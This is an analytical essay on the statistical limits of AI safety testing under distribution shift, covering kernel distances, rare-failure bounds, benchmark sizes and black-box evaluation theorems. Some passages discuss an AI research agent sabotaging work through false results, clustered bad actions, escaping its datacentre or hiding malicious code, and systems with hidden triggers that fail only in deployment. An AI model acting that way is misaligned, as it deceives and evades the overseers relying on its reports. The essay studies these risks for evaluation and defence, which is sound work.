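The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, avoids the choice of a highest moment. It starts from a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the squared distance as

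MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent test prompts, and y and y′ are independent real requests. If inputs resemble others from their own distribution more than they resemble inputs from the other one, MMD is positive. Equivalently, it is the largest difference between the averages of any function under P and Q, among functions whose size and roughness stay within a limit set by the kernel.

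A kernel is *characteristic* if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. According to *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), Gaussian kernels are characteristic but linear ones are not. A polynomial kernel of degree two is not characteristic either, because it compares only means, variances and other second moments.

A Gaussian kernel distinguishes the uniform and three-point distributions, but the distance depends heavily on the kernel's width, σ. MMD is about 0.47 with σ = 0.1 but only about 0.0022 with σ = 1, because with a wide kernel it depends mainly on the low moments, which are the same for both distributions. One of the tests that Gretton and colleagues propose treats a measured MMD above about 4.9/√n as evidence of a difference at the 5% level, where n is the number of inputs from each distribution. This threshold falls below 0.47 with about 110 inputs from each,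 but below 0.0022 only with about 5 million.

No kernel avoids this problem entirely. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, prove under general conditions that different distributions can have an MMD as small as we like. One of their examples multiplies a density by a rapid wave, such as 1 + ½ sin(νπx). As the frequency ν rises, MMD shrinks towards zero. If the original density is uniform between −1 and 1 and ν is a whole number, TV stays at about 0.16. If an assistant failed wherever the wave was above its average, its failure rate would be about 16 percentage points higher under the new density than under the original, however small MMD became.

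Switching to a different test would not help. Gretton and colleagues show that no test can guarantee detection at a fixed sample size without assumptions about how P and Q differ. Estimating TV from samples faces the same obstacle.

A characteristic kernel therefore solves one problem that is specific to finite moments, since the distance between two different distributions can no longer be exactly zero. It does not help with an input that is rare in deployment. For the mixture Q = (1 − ε)P + εR,

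MMD(P, Q) = ε · MMD(P, R).

For a Gaussian kernel, MMD(P, R) is at most √2, so if ε is one in a million, MMD(P, Q) is at most 0.0000014. The threshold of 4.9/√n falls that low only with about 12 trillion inputs from each distribution. Gretton and colleagues offer a more sensitive test, but the smallest difference it can detect also shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

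The same proportionality holds for every distance defined as the largest difference in averages over a fixed set of functions, including TV and the HΔH-divergence. If a fraction ε of the inputs from P is replaced with inputs from R, each average changes by ε times its difference between P and R, so the largest change is also scaled by ε. For TV, the result is ε · TV(P, R), which is at most ε. This correctly limits the change in the failure rate, since changing one input in a million can't raise the rate by more than one in a million. The limit is inadequate when failures on those inputs can do far more harm than failures on the others.

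A distance can give rare inputs more weight if it compares functions with very large values. The *Wasserstein distance* multiplies how much probability has to move by how far it moves. Sriperumbudur and colleagues consider a distribution concentrated at 0 and move a fraction 1/n of it to the value n. As n grows, TV is 1/n and MMD with a Gaussian kernel also shrinks to zero, but the Wasserstein distance stays at 1. This distance would give extra weight to a rare question about a 3-kilogram dose, because 3 kilograms is far from the usual doses, but not to a rare and dangerous question with ordinary features. To weight that question by its harm, the developer would have to include a function that is large on exactly such inputs, which requires knowing in advance which inputs are dangerous.

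## Average error and the risk of a single severe failure

The last premise in the argument from test results to deployed behaviour is that expected error is what matters when deciding whether to deploy. A failure rate counts all failures equally. Suppose assistants A and B each fail on 1 request in 10,000. All of A's failures are clumsy sentences. So are B's, except that one in every thousand recommends a fatal dose. If the test and deployment distributions are the same for both assistants, every bound on the failure rate gives them the same upper limit, yet over a billion requests B will recommend a fatal dose about 100 times.

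### Putting the harm into the loss

The developer can score a clumsy sentence as 1 and a fatal dose as 1,000,000. A's expected loss is then 0.0001 and B's is about 0.1, a thousand times higher. So an average can reflect severity, provided the developer can estimate that average. But a test of 10,000 prompts has only about a 0.1% chance of producing one of B's fatal answers, so the two assistants would look equally good in nearly every such test.

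The total variation bound allows the expected loss to rise by up to M · TV, so the allowed rise grows in proportion to the harm. With M at a million, a TV of 0.05 allows a rise of 50,000. To bring that down to 0.05, the developer would need a TV of 0.00000005, a million times smaller. Even if the distributions differed only in the frequencies of three topics, estimating TV to within that margin would take about 8 quadrillion inputs from each, by the formula for agent tasks given earlier. A service with a billion requests a day would need about 22,000 years to collect them.

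Alternatively, the developer can score an answer as 1 if it gives a fatal dose and 0 otherwise. M is then 1 again, but even if the rate of fatal answers in evaluation is zero, a TV of 0.05 allows up to 50 million of them in a billion requests.

### At least one failure in a billion requests

Some harms are so severe or irreversible that a developer wants to avoid even one. The relevant quantity is then the probability of at least one failure. If each request independently leads to a severe failure with probability p, all N requests avoid one with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one failure is

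1 − (1 − p)^N.

The expected number of failures is Np. For a billion requests:

| Severe failures per request (p) | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | almost exactly 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 1% |

B is in the top row, where the chance of avoiding every failure is about 4 in 10^44. To keep the chance of any fatal answer to 1%, the rate of fatal answers has to be about 1 in 100 billion. The TV bound could guarantee that rate only if TV were also no larger than about 1 in 100 billion.

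The expected number of failures is Np whether or not the failures are independent, but the chance of at least one depends on how they cluster. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the assistant has learned a wrong dose for a common drug. If it has, it will give 10,000 fatal answers, and otherwise it will give none. The expected number of fatal answers is still 100, but the chance of at least one is 1%. A developer might reasonably judge this system differently from B, although the two have the same average.

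### What a clean test establishes

Now suppose there is no shift at all, and n independent test prompts produce no severe failure. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients without complications. At 30 patients, the rule gives a limit of 10%, and the exact limit is 9.5%.

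Kaur applies the exact calculation to safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. At that rate, it would fail 5.7 million times in a billion requests. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572 prompts without a failure. By the same calculation, B's rate of 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million prompts, and 1 in 100 billion would take about 300 billion.

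Small benchmarks are much more informative about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. If a model passes all 520 prompts, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise by a factor of about 14. If it fails exactly one, they still rise by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% failure rate would typically fail about five. Seven of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined are large enough to rule out a 1% rate at the usual standard. When the rates compared are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, passing all 520 prompts changes the odds by only about 0.3%, but a single failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

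Kaur also works out how much evidence a regulator needs, given how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the regulator initially considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. The regulator then needs 915 prompts without a failure before approving release. If releasing an unsafe model is a million times as bad, the regulator needs about 2,740 prompts, only three times as many, because the number grows with the logarithm of this ratio. This holds only if the two failure rates stay the same. If each failure does a million times the harm, a regulator who wants to keep expected harm at the same level has to require a failure rate a million times lower, which takes roughly a million times as many prompts.

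All these figures assume independent prompts, but benchmark authors often write many variants of one template. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others, so each additional variant provides less evidence. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153, and the upper limit rises to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly for a formal interval.

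Kaur uses an example from Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. It reported that four prompts had produced at least one response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card does not give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640 sampled.

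Sampling each prompt only once or a few times can also miss failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that every model it tested failed on some repeated attempts, and that harmful responses occurred at every setting of output randomness. If a prompt leads to a failure 1% of the time, three attempts will all succeed 97% of the time, but a thousand users who send that prompt will see about ten failures. Testing many prompts once each can still give a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but it provides little evidence that any particular prompt is safe.

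Testing by skilled attackers can reveal more in fewer attempts than a fixed benchmark can. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, that one result is as informative as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure, when the benchmark is used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from 0.05%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers try, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. The developer has to run the campaign against a model known to be unsafe to estimate the 90% figure, and the 10% figure is harder to estimate because it requires a model known to be safe.

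*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that the 95% limit can mislead a developer who uses it as a best estimate. Suppose an old assistant is known to fail on 0.1% of requests, and a new one has passed all 520 of its tests. Using the new assistant's limit of 0.57% as its failure rate would favour keeping the old one, even if all the developer's other evidence suggests that the new one is safer. The paper recommends combining the test result with that other evidence and basing the decision on the whole range of plausible failure rates.

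### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers dealt with numbers like these decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that critical systems on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

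In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculate how much testing it would take to demonstrate a comparable level of safety. Their example is a control program that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. It receives ten inputs a second, or 360,000 per flight, so by the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, its failure probability per input can be at most about 3 in 10^15. One copy with that failure rate would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would be 114 years, and one failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

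Some engineers hoped to avoid such long tests by extrapolating from how a program's failure rate falls as bugs are fixed. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so each remaining fault is harder to find and removing it improves the program less. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

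Littlewood and Strigini also calculate the chance that a system will keep working. For an observer with no prior knowledge of its failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without failing. Its chance of repeating its clean record is therefore only 50%. Applied to prompts, the formula gives an assistant with 300,000 clean tests a 0.03% chance of handling the next billion requests without a severe failure. Raising that chance to 99% would take 99 billion clean tests.

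Other evidence can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that a developer's past successes usually add little. Suppose the developer has released ten systems, and each met its reliability target. Someone with no prior knowledge would estimate an 11/12 chance that the next system will meet its target, which leaves an 8% chance that it won't. Even this estimate assumes that the new system resembles the old ones in every relevant way.

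Assistants are easier to test than flight-control programs in one respect, because a developer can run many copies at once without waiting for prompts to arrive in real time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at the debate after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The uncertainty then shifts to the test equipment and the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether an output is correct.

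For an assistant, the oracle is often an automated grader. If it detects 90% of fatal answers, the upper limit after a clean test rises only slightly, from 3/n to about 3.3/n. But if it cannot recognise a newly discovered drug interaction, no number of clean tests will reveal answers that omit it.

Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit on what testing can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. They say they never set the fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 that readers of the original paper often attributed to them. They also recommend considering the probability that a system has no fault at all, which matters for a system in long use. If a developer is 99% sure that a certain failure is impossible, the chance of ever seeing it is at most 1%, however many requests arrive. For any fixed failure rate above zero, that chance approaches 100% as requests accumulate.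 A language model usually gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so ruling out a failure completely normally requires safeguards outside the model.

### When average performance is enough

Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* (2021) describes when average performance is enough. Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In particular, the system must not be able to seize control or corrupt its own training before people can correct it.

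Under these conditions, a shift between evaluation and deployment matters much less. The system may perform badly on new kinds of input at first, but its developer trains it on those inputs and it improves. Christiano's formal target for T decisions is a total shortfall, relative to a system that does what people intend, of at most a constant times

ρ · k · √T,

where ρ is the most that any one decision can cost, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before the developer can retrain it on the results. When T quadruples, the permitted total only doubles, so the permitted average per decision halves. But the total is proportional to ρ, just as the TV bound is proportional to M.

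The delay k can be large even if the developer reacts quickly. Suppose B receives a billion requests a day, and the developer takes a week to find the fatal answers and retrain the model. By then, B will have answered 7 billion requests and given about 700 fatal answers.

Retraining is known to meet this target only for convex losses, a simple mathematical case that does not include neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but does not prove it. The argument also assumes that the developer can judge decisions correctly. Christiano points out that even if every decision is low-stakes, things could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand. Average performance is therefore enough only if the loss also measures that gradual harm.

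### A safety case that tolerates some errors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses Christiano's distinction. The sketch comes mainly from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results.

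During training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is correct, and a judge simulating human judgement picks the winner. The researchers argue that, under several unproven assumptions, this would make the agent honest enough to err in at most a fraction ε of cases. Continued training during use would keep the error rate below ε. The final step is to show that errors at this rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

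For that step, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as the agent could make it. They then ask how many bad actions (Z) the agent would need to succeed at sabotage, and whether it could take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 1 in 1,000, and errors are independent. The chance of sabotage is then about 1 in 9 million if Z is 10, and 63% if Z is 1.

Errors are much more dangerous when they occur in the same run. If one run in 1,000 consists entirely of bad actions and the others contain none, the average error rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of ten or more bad actions in a run is 0.1%, about 9,000 times higher than if errors were independent. An agent that sabotages deliberately might behave this way, so the developer also needs evidence about how errors cluster within a run.

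Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can do great damage. Retraining would come too late, and a low error rate would not rule out the harm. They suggest that severe errors might be rarer than mild ones because human judges may be less likely to miss severe errors. That would make a low average error rate more reassuring, but they say they are far from confident in their ideas for high-stakes settings. A test with no severe errors is also weak evidence about how rare such errors are.

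### Limiting what the system can do

A developer can also reduce the harm any failure can cause. In the TV bound, lowering M from a million to a thousand helps as much as making the distance a thousand times smaller, and it may be much easier. For example, a pharmacy could let an assistant prepare orders but have a simple separate program reject any dose above a fixed maximum. A mistake by the assistant could then no longer lead to an order for a 3-kilogram dose, although a permitted dose could still interact dangerously with another drug.

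Littlewood and Strigini describe this approach in the British nuclear industry. Under the industry's guidelines, engineers had to assume that safety-critical software fails at least once in every 10,000 times it is needed, whatever its developers claimed. Plants therefore had to be safe without near-perfect software, which in practice meant separate protection mechanisms. Two mechanisms that each fail once in 10,000 times will fail together once in 100 million times if their failures are independent. But the failures often aren't independent, because the same conditions can defeat both mechanisms. A second AI model that checks an assistant's answers may likewise fail on the same unusual question as the assistant.

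In the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for a fixed period such as 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues estimate that one run could replace one to two weeks of human work, so the agent would be useful despite these restrictions. But it can't consult live sources, act on its findings outside the datacentre or continue a project from one run to the next, and it isn't given questions that require value judgements.

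These limits need evidence too. The agent might escape from the datacentre, hide malicious code in its output or interfere with the reset. Continued training might enable it to commit sabotage with fewer bad actions. Its papers also influence what people do, and even a chat assistant that can only write text can cause a death if someone follows its advice.

Stricter limits lower M further, but they also remove functions people want. An agent that can't spend money can't book a flight. Littlewood and Strigini observe that designers tend to use software's flexibility to add functions, even when this makes the software less reliable, and that some of those functions improve safety. Computerised flight controls, for example, can protect an aircraft from some pilot errors. Removing the software would also remove that protection, so a fair comparison has to include the accidents the software prevents.

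## Density ratios and failures the evaluation never samples

If a developer cannot limit the harm a failure does, the failure has to stay rare. The total variation bound cannot guarantee this, because it adds the same amount to every failure rate, even a tiny one. A bound that multiplies the rate by a moderate factor could, because a tiny rate would stay small.

### Limiting the density ratio

The *density ratio* of an input, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), is how many times more probable the input is in deployment than in evaluation. Let A be the set of inputs on which the assistant fails, and suppose that no input has a ratio above W. Then

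Q(A) = Σ w(x) P(x) ≤ W · Σ P(x) = W · P(A), where both sums run over A.

If P(A) is 1 in 100,000 and W is 20, the deployment failure rate is at most 2 in 10,000. That is up to 200,000 failures in a billion requests, compared with 10,000 at the evaluation rate. Under covariate shift, the same argument gives R(Q) ≤ W · R(P) for any nonnegative loss. The maximum loss M doesn't appear in this bound, so assigning a fatal dose a loss of a million does not loosen it.

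The largest ratio in the earlier table of topics is 5, so the assistant's failure rate is at most 0.0005 under this bound, compared with at most 0.0501 under the TV bound.

Neither a small W nor a small TV guarantees the other. With W = 20, all real requests could come from one-twentieth of the test distribution, which makes TV 0.95, yet a rare failure would remain fairly rare. Conversely, TV can be one in a billion while the ratio is infinite for some inputs.

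A ceiling on the ratio is a strong condition. If no ratio exceeds 20, then one test prompt in twenty is, in effect, a draw from deployment. By the rule of three, 100,000 tests without a failure limit the evaluation failure rate to 3 in 100,000, and multiplying by 20 limits the deployment failure rate to 6 in 10,000. A developer would get the same limit from 5,000 prompts drawn from deployment, again without a failure. One way to guarantee W = 20 is to take a twentieth of the test prompts from real traffic, provided that the traffic doesn't change after release.

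Density ratios multiply over the steps of an interaction. Suppose each next input is at most 1.05 times as probable in deployment as in the test, whatever the history. The ratio for a whole interaction of 100 steps can then reach 1.05^100, or about 132. If the limit per step is 1.2, the ratio can reach about 83 million.

### Averaging the ratio instead

A single unusual input can make W enormous. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, replace the maximum with a kind of average. They studied how to combine classifiers trained on several sources, such as reviews of different products, for use on a new one. For any order α above 1, the *Rényi divergence* is

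D_α = [1/(α − 1)] · ln Σ P(x) w(x)^α.

For α = 2, e^(D₂) is the average density ratio over real requests. Higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios, and as α grows, e^(D_α) approaches the maximum ratio.

The bound follows from *Hölder's inequality*. For two non-negative quantities u and v, the average of u · v is at most

[average of u^α]^(1/α) · [average of v^β]^(1/β), where β = α/(α − 1).

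We take the averages over test inputs, let u be the density ratio, and let v be 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. The average of u · v is then Q(A). The first factor equals e^(D_α) raised to the power (α − 1)/α, and the second equals P(A) raised to the same power. Therefore

Q(A) ≤ [e^(D_α) · P(A)]^((α−1)/α).

The exponent is below 1, which weakens the bound for rare failures. The table shows the result for P(A) = 0.00001 if e^(D_α) is 20 at the order in question.

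| Order α | Limit on Q(A) | Failures allowed in a billion requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.014 | 14 million |
| 3 | 0.0034 | 3.4 million |
| 5 | 0.0011 | 1.1 million |
| 10 | 0.00047 | 470,000 |
| Infinite (maximum ratio) | 0.0002 | 200,000 |

At order 2, the bound scales with the square root of the evaluation failure rate, so making failures 100 times rarer in evaluation lowers the bound only tenfold. Guaranteeing a deployment failure rate of at most one in a million would require an evaluation failure rate of at most 5 in 10^14.

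A better proof could not tighten this limit much, because Mansour and colleagues construct a deployment distribution that nearly reaches it. They make every input in the failure set more common by the same factor and all other inputs slightly rarer. With the numbers above, the ratio on the failure set can be about 1,378 while the average ratio over real requests stays below 20. The failure rate is then 0.0138, close to the limit of 0.0141.

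### Choosing the order to suit the event

The developer can calculate the bound at several orders and keep the lowest result. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) develop this idea in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* for small probabilities computed from a model that may be slightly wrong, such as the probability that a data queue overflows its buffer. Their bounds hold for all events of a given probability, so a developer could apply them without knowing which inputs cause failures.

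Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, uses an example to show why the order matters. Two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 0.05 are almost identical, but their density ratio grows without limit far from the centre. Suppose a feature of the prompts follows the first curve in evaluation and the second in deployment. Suppose also that a failure depends only on this feature and has probability 0.00001 in evaluation.

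| Measure of closeness | Its value | Limit on Q(A) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Maximum ratio | infinite | none |
| e^(D_α) at α = 2 | 1.0025 | 0.0032 |
| e^(D_α) at α = 10 | 1.013 | 0.000032 |
| e^(D_α) at α = 96 | 1.13 | 0.0000127 |

The most harmful failure set, the far right tail, has a deployment probability of 0.0000125. The best Rényi bound is within 2% of that probability, while the TV bound is 1,600 times too high. We can guarantee a bound on rare failures here because we know both curves exactly, including their tails.

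Dupuis and colleagues also show that no order makes their bound informative unless the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln w(x) over real requests, is below −ln P(A). For a failure with probability 1 in 100,000, this threshold is about 11.5. Above it, the upper bound on the failure rate is 100%.

### Inputs missing from the test

If an input can occur in deployment but not in evaluation, its density ratio is infinite. W and every Rényi divergence of order above 1 are then infinite too, even if the input turns up only once in a billion requests. For the assistant that receives 5% of its requests in an untested language, TV is 0.05 but the density ratio has no finite bound.

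The developer can rescue part of the bound by setting the troublesome inputs aside. For any chosen W,

Q(A) ≤ W · P(A) + Q(inputs with a ratio above W).

If 0.1% of real requests have a ratio above 20, the limit for the earlier failure is 0.0002 + 0.001 = 0.0012. Most of this is the 0.001 term, which counts every request with a ratio above 20 as a failure. The test gives little information about these requests.

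Those requests are hard to find. Suppose one kind of question makes up 1 in a million test prompts and 1 in 10,000 real requests, a ratio of 100. A developer who compares 100,000 inputs from each will typically find about ten such questions among the real requests and none among the test prompts. At 95% confidence, these counts are compatible with any ratio above about 3, including an infinite one. The developer can estimate the ratio well for common questions, but those ratios matter less for a rare failure.

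Even for this comparison, the developer must already know which kind of question to count. Shalizi points out that estimating the ratio for every input is as hard as estimating a probability density, which is very hard when inputs have many features. In their survey table, Redko and colleagues mark the Rényi bound as free of terms that nobody can estimate. This is an advantage over a bound with λ, but a divergence estimated from a sample that misses the inputs with the largest ratios will usually be too low.

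### Reweighting the test results

Instead of using the worst-case bound, a developer might estimate the deployment failure rate directly by multiplying each test loss by its prompt's density ratio and averaging the results. This is called reweighting, or *importance weighting*. Under covariate shift, the estimate is right on average if the ratios are correct and the test covers every kind of input on which the system can fail in deployment.

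The importance-weighted estimate can still be far off in any one sample. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the variance of the weights is e^(D₂) − 1, and give guarantees for unbounded weights when this variance is finite. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) states that a weighted classifier converges only if the average squared weight is finite.

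Cortes and colleagues illustrate the danger with two bell curves centred on the same value. If the standard deviation is 1 in evaluation and 10 in deployment, the most extreme of 100,000 test inputs typically lies about 4.5 from the centre, but about 65% of deployment inputs lie further out, where the test has no samples. That extreme test input gets a weight of more than 2,000, while an input at the centre gets 0.1, so a handful of extreme inputs dominates the estimate. For two such curves, the variance of the weights is finite only if the evaluation curve is at least about 0.71 times as wide as the deployment curve.

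The amount of testing needed also depends on the failure set. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that a good estimate of a rare event's probability generally takes about e^K samples, where K is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here, K would be the divergence between the distribution of real requests that cause failures and the distribution of all test prompts.

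Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace this approximate threshold with an exact condition. It uses the density ratio of a random real request that causes a failure, divided by Q(A). For the relative error of the estimate to vanish, this quotient must become negligible compared with the number of tests, with probability approaching 1. If the density ratio is the same throughout A, the quotient is 1/P(A), so the developer needs many more than 1/P(A) tests.

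Knowing the ratios exactly therefore cannot make up for a test that misses the failures. Beh and colleagues note that the estimate is exactly zero whenever no sample lands in the failure set. With 100,000 tests, this happens 37% of the time if P(A) is 1 in 100,000, and 90% of the time if P(A) is 1 in a million. Even more tests are needed if real failures concentrate in a small part of A. If P(A) is 1 in 100,000 and nearly all real failures come from a part with a thousandth of that probability, the developer would need 100 million tests, on average, to sample that part once.

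Chatterjee and Diaconis caution against judging an estimate's accuracy by its sample variance. If no test prompt causes a failure, every weighted loss is zero, so the sample variance is also zero and the estimate looks perfectly precise, even if the evaluation has missed failures.

### Two systems with the same test results

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves a limit on what any method can learn about a system using only its outputs on test inputs drawn from P. The proof compares two systems that behave identically except on a *trigger set* S, which has probability ε in evaluation and δ in deployment. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contains almost no snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region.

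We can follow the proof with ε set to one in a million and δ to 0.1. The first system never fails. The second fails on every input in S and nowhere else, so its *loss gap* L, the difference between its average loss on S and elsewhere, is 1. A tester runs 100,000 random prompts and then estimates the deployment failure rate. The true rate is 0 for the first system and 0.1 for the second.

Give both systems the same test prompt. Their outputs can differ only if the prompt is in S, which has probability 0.000001. All 100,000 prompts miss S with probability

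(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.905.

In that case the two systems produce the same results, and no analysis of those results can tell them apart.

Now toss a fair coin to decide which system the tester receives. Any estimate falls on one side of the midpoint, 0.05. If it falls on the wrong side, it is off by at least 0.05. Because the results are uninformative at least 90.5% of the time, even the best method picks the wrong side with a probability of at least 0.905/2, or about 0.452. The expected error is therefore at least 0.05 × 0.452 ≈ 0.023. This is an average over the two systems, so for at least one of them the expected error is that large. For n tests, the general result is

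expected error ≥ (δL/4) · (1 − ε)^n.

A more direct calculation doubles the figure. When no test prompt falls in S, the errors of any single estimate for the two systems add up to at least 0.1. The tester does best by guessing 0.05, which is off by 0.05 for either system, so the expected error is at least 0.905 × 0.05, or about 0.045. For comparison, an error of 0.02 in the failure rate amounts to 20 million failures in a billion requests.

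The tester correctly infers from 100,000 clean tests that the second system's failure rate in evaluation is below 3 in 100,000, and the true rate is well below that limit. But the tester would be wrong to apply the same limit to deployment. It takes a million evaluation tests, on average, to reach the trigger set once.

The earlier bounds all still hold. TV between evaluation and deployment is at least δ − ε, or 0.099999, and adding it to the second system's evaluation error of 0.000001 gives 0.1, its actual failure rate. The density ratio on the trigger set is 100,000, and multiplying the evaluation error by that also gives 0.1. Both bounds are exact if the developer knows the distances. But the developer cannot learn either distance from test results, which don't show how often users will send inputs from S.

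### Adaptive tests, internals and real requests

A skilled tester doesn't just draw random prompts. Someone who suspects a problem with an untested language can write a prompt in that language and may find the failure at once. Srivastava therefore proves a second theorem for testers who choose each query in light of earlier answers and can use any input they like. With n queries, some system in the class that Srivastava considers forces an expected error of at least

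(εL/4) · (1 − nε).

In the example this is about 0.0000002, roughly 100,000 times smaller than the limit for random testing. In the proof, the trigger set is chosen at random, so every new query has the same probability ε of hitting it, whatever the tester has learned. But such a set also has an average probability of only ε in deployment. The theorem therefore shows that adaptive testing cannot reliably find a well-hidden set in few queries, but not that an adaptive tester must miss a failure affecting 10% of real requests. Srivastava also proves that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, some systems can behave unsafely throughout deployment without any computationally feasible set of queries revealing it.

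A developer with access to the system's internals and samples of real requests could estimate δ. Srivastava analyses a *probe*, a program that reads the model's internal state and flags inputs in the trigger set. If the developer knows the probe's error rates, they can estimate δ from the share of real requests it flags. Access to the internals alone would not be enough, because δ depends on what users send.

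Srivastava's theorem shows that about 1.2 million inputs from each distribution are enough to estimate the deployment failure rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, using a probe that is right 95% of the time on inputs both inside and outside the trigger set. For an estimate to within 0.0001, the sufficient number rises to 12 billion.

One step in the theorem's proof is too optimistic because it counts every evaluation input toward the estimate of average loss on the trigger set, when only inputs from that set contribute. If ε is one in a million, 1.2 million test prompts would contain about one input from the trigger set and some 60,000 that the probe flagged by mistake. To learn how badly the system behaves on the trigger set, the developer would have to judge its answers to flagged requests from deployment.

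If people can judge answers to real requests, a simpler method needs no probe. A standard bound shows that about 18,500 randomly chosen and correctly judged answers are enough to estimate the failure rate to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Before release, the developer would have to use substitute traffic, perhaps from a trial. Srivastava notes that this adds an error of up to L times the TV between the substitute and real deployment, which is the same TV bound with the trial in place of the test.

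### Are such systems typical?

Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems concern worst cases and do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. A defender of testing could add that a neural network uses the same parameters for all its inputs, so a model that answers medication questions well in ten languages may well do so in an eleventh. The image classifiers that Rosenfeld and Garg studied also did much better under shift than they would have with labels chosen to make them fail. If failures usually spread across similar inputs, a system that fails on 10% of real requests should show some sign of it in testing.

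If the second system also failed on even 1 in 10,000 ordinary test prompts, it would fail about ten times in 100,000 tests, and the chance of seeing no failures would drop from 90.5% to about 0.004%. The two systems would then be easy to tell apart, and the theorem would no longer apply because it requires them to behave identically outside the trigger set.

Without such a trace, confidence has to come from something other than the tests. A developer who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the system is of the second kind should still put the chance at about 0.9% after 100,000 clean tests. If the developer is right that such systems are very rare, the assistant is probably safe, but the tests provided almost none of the support for that conclusion.

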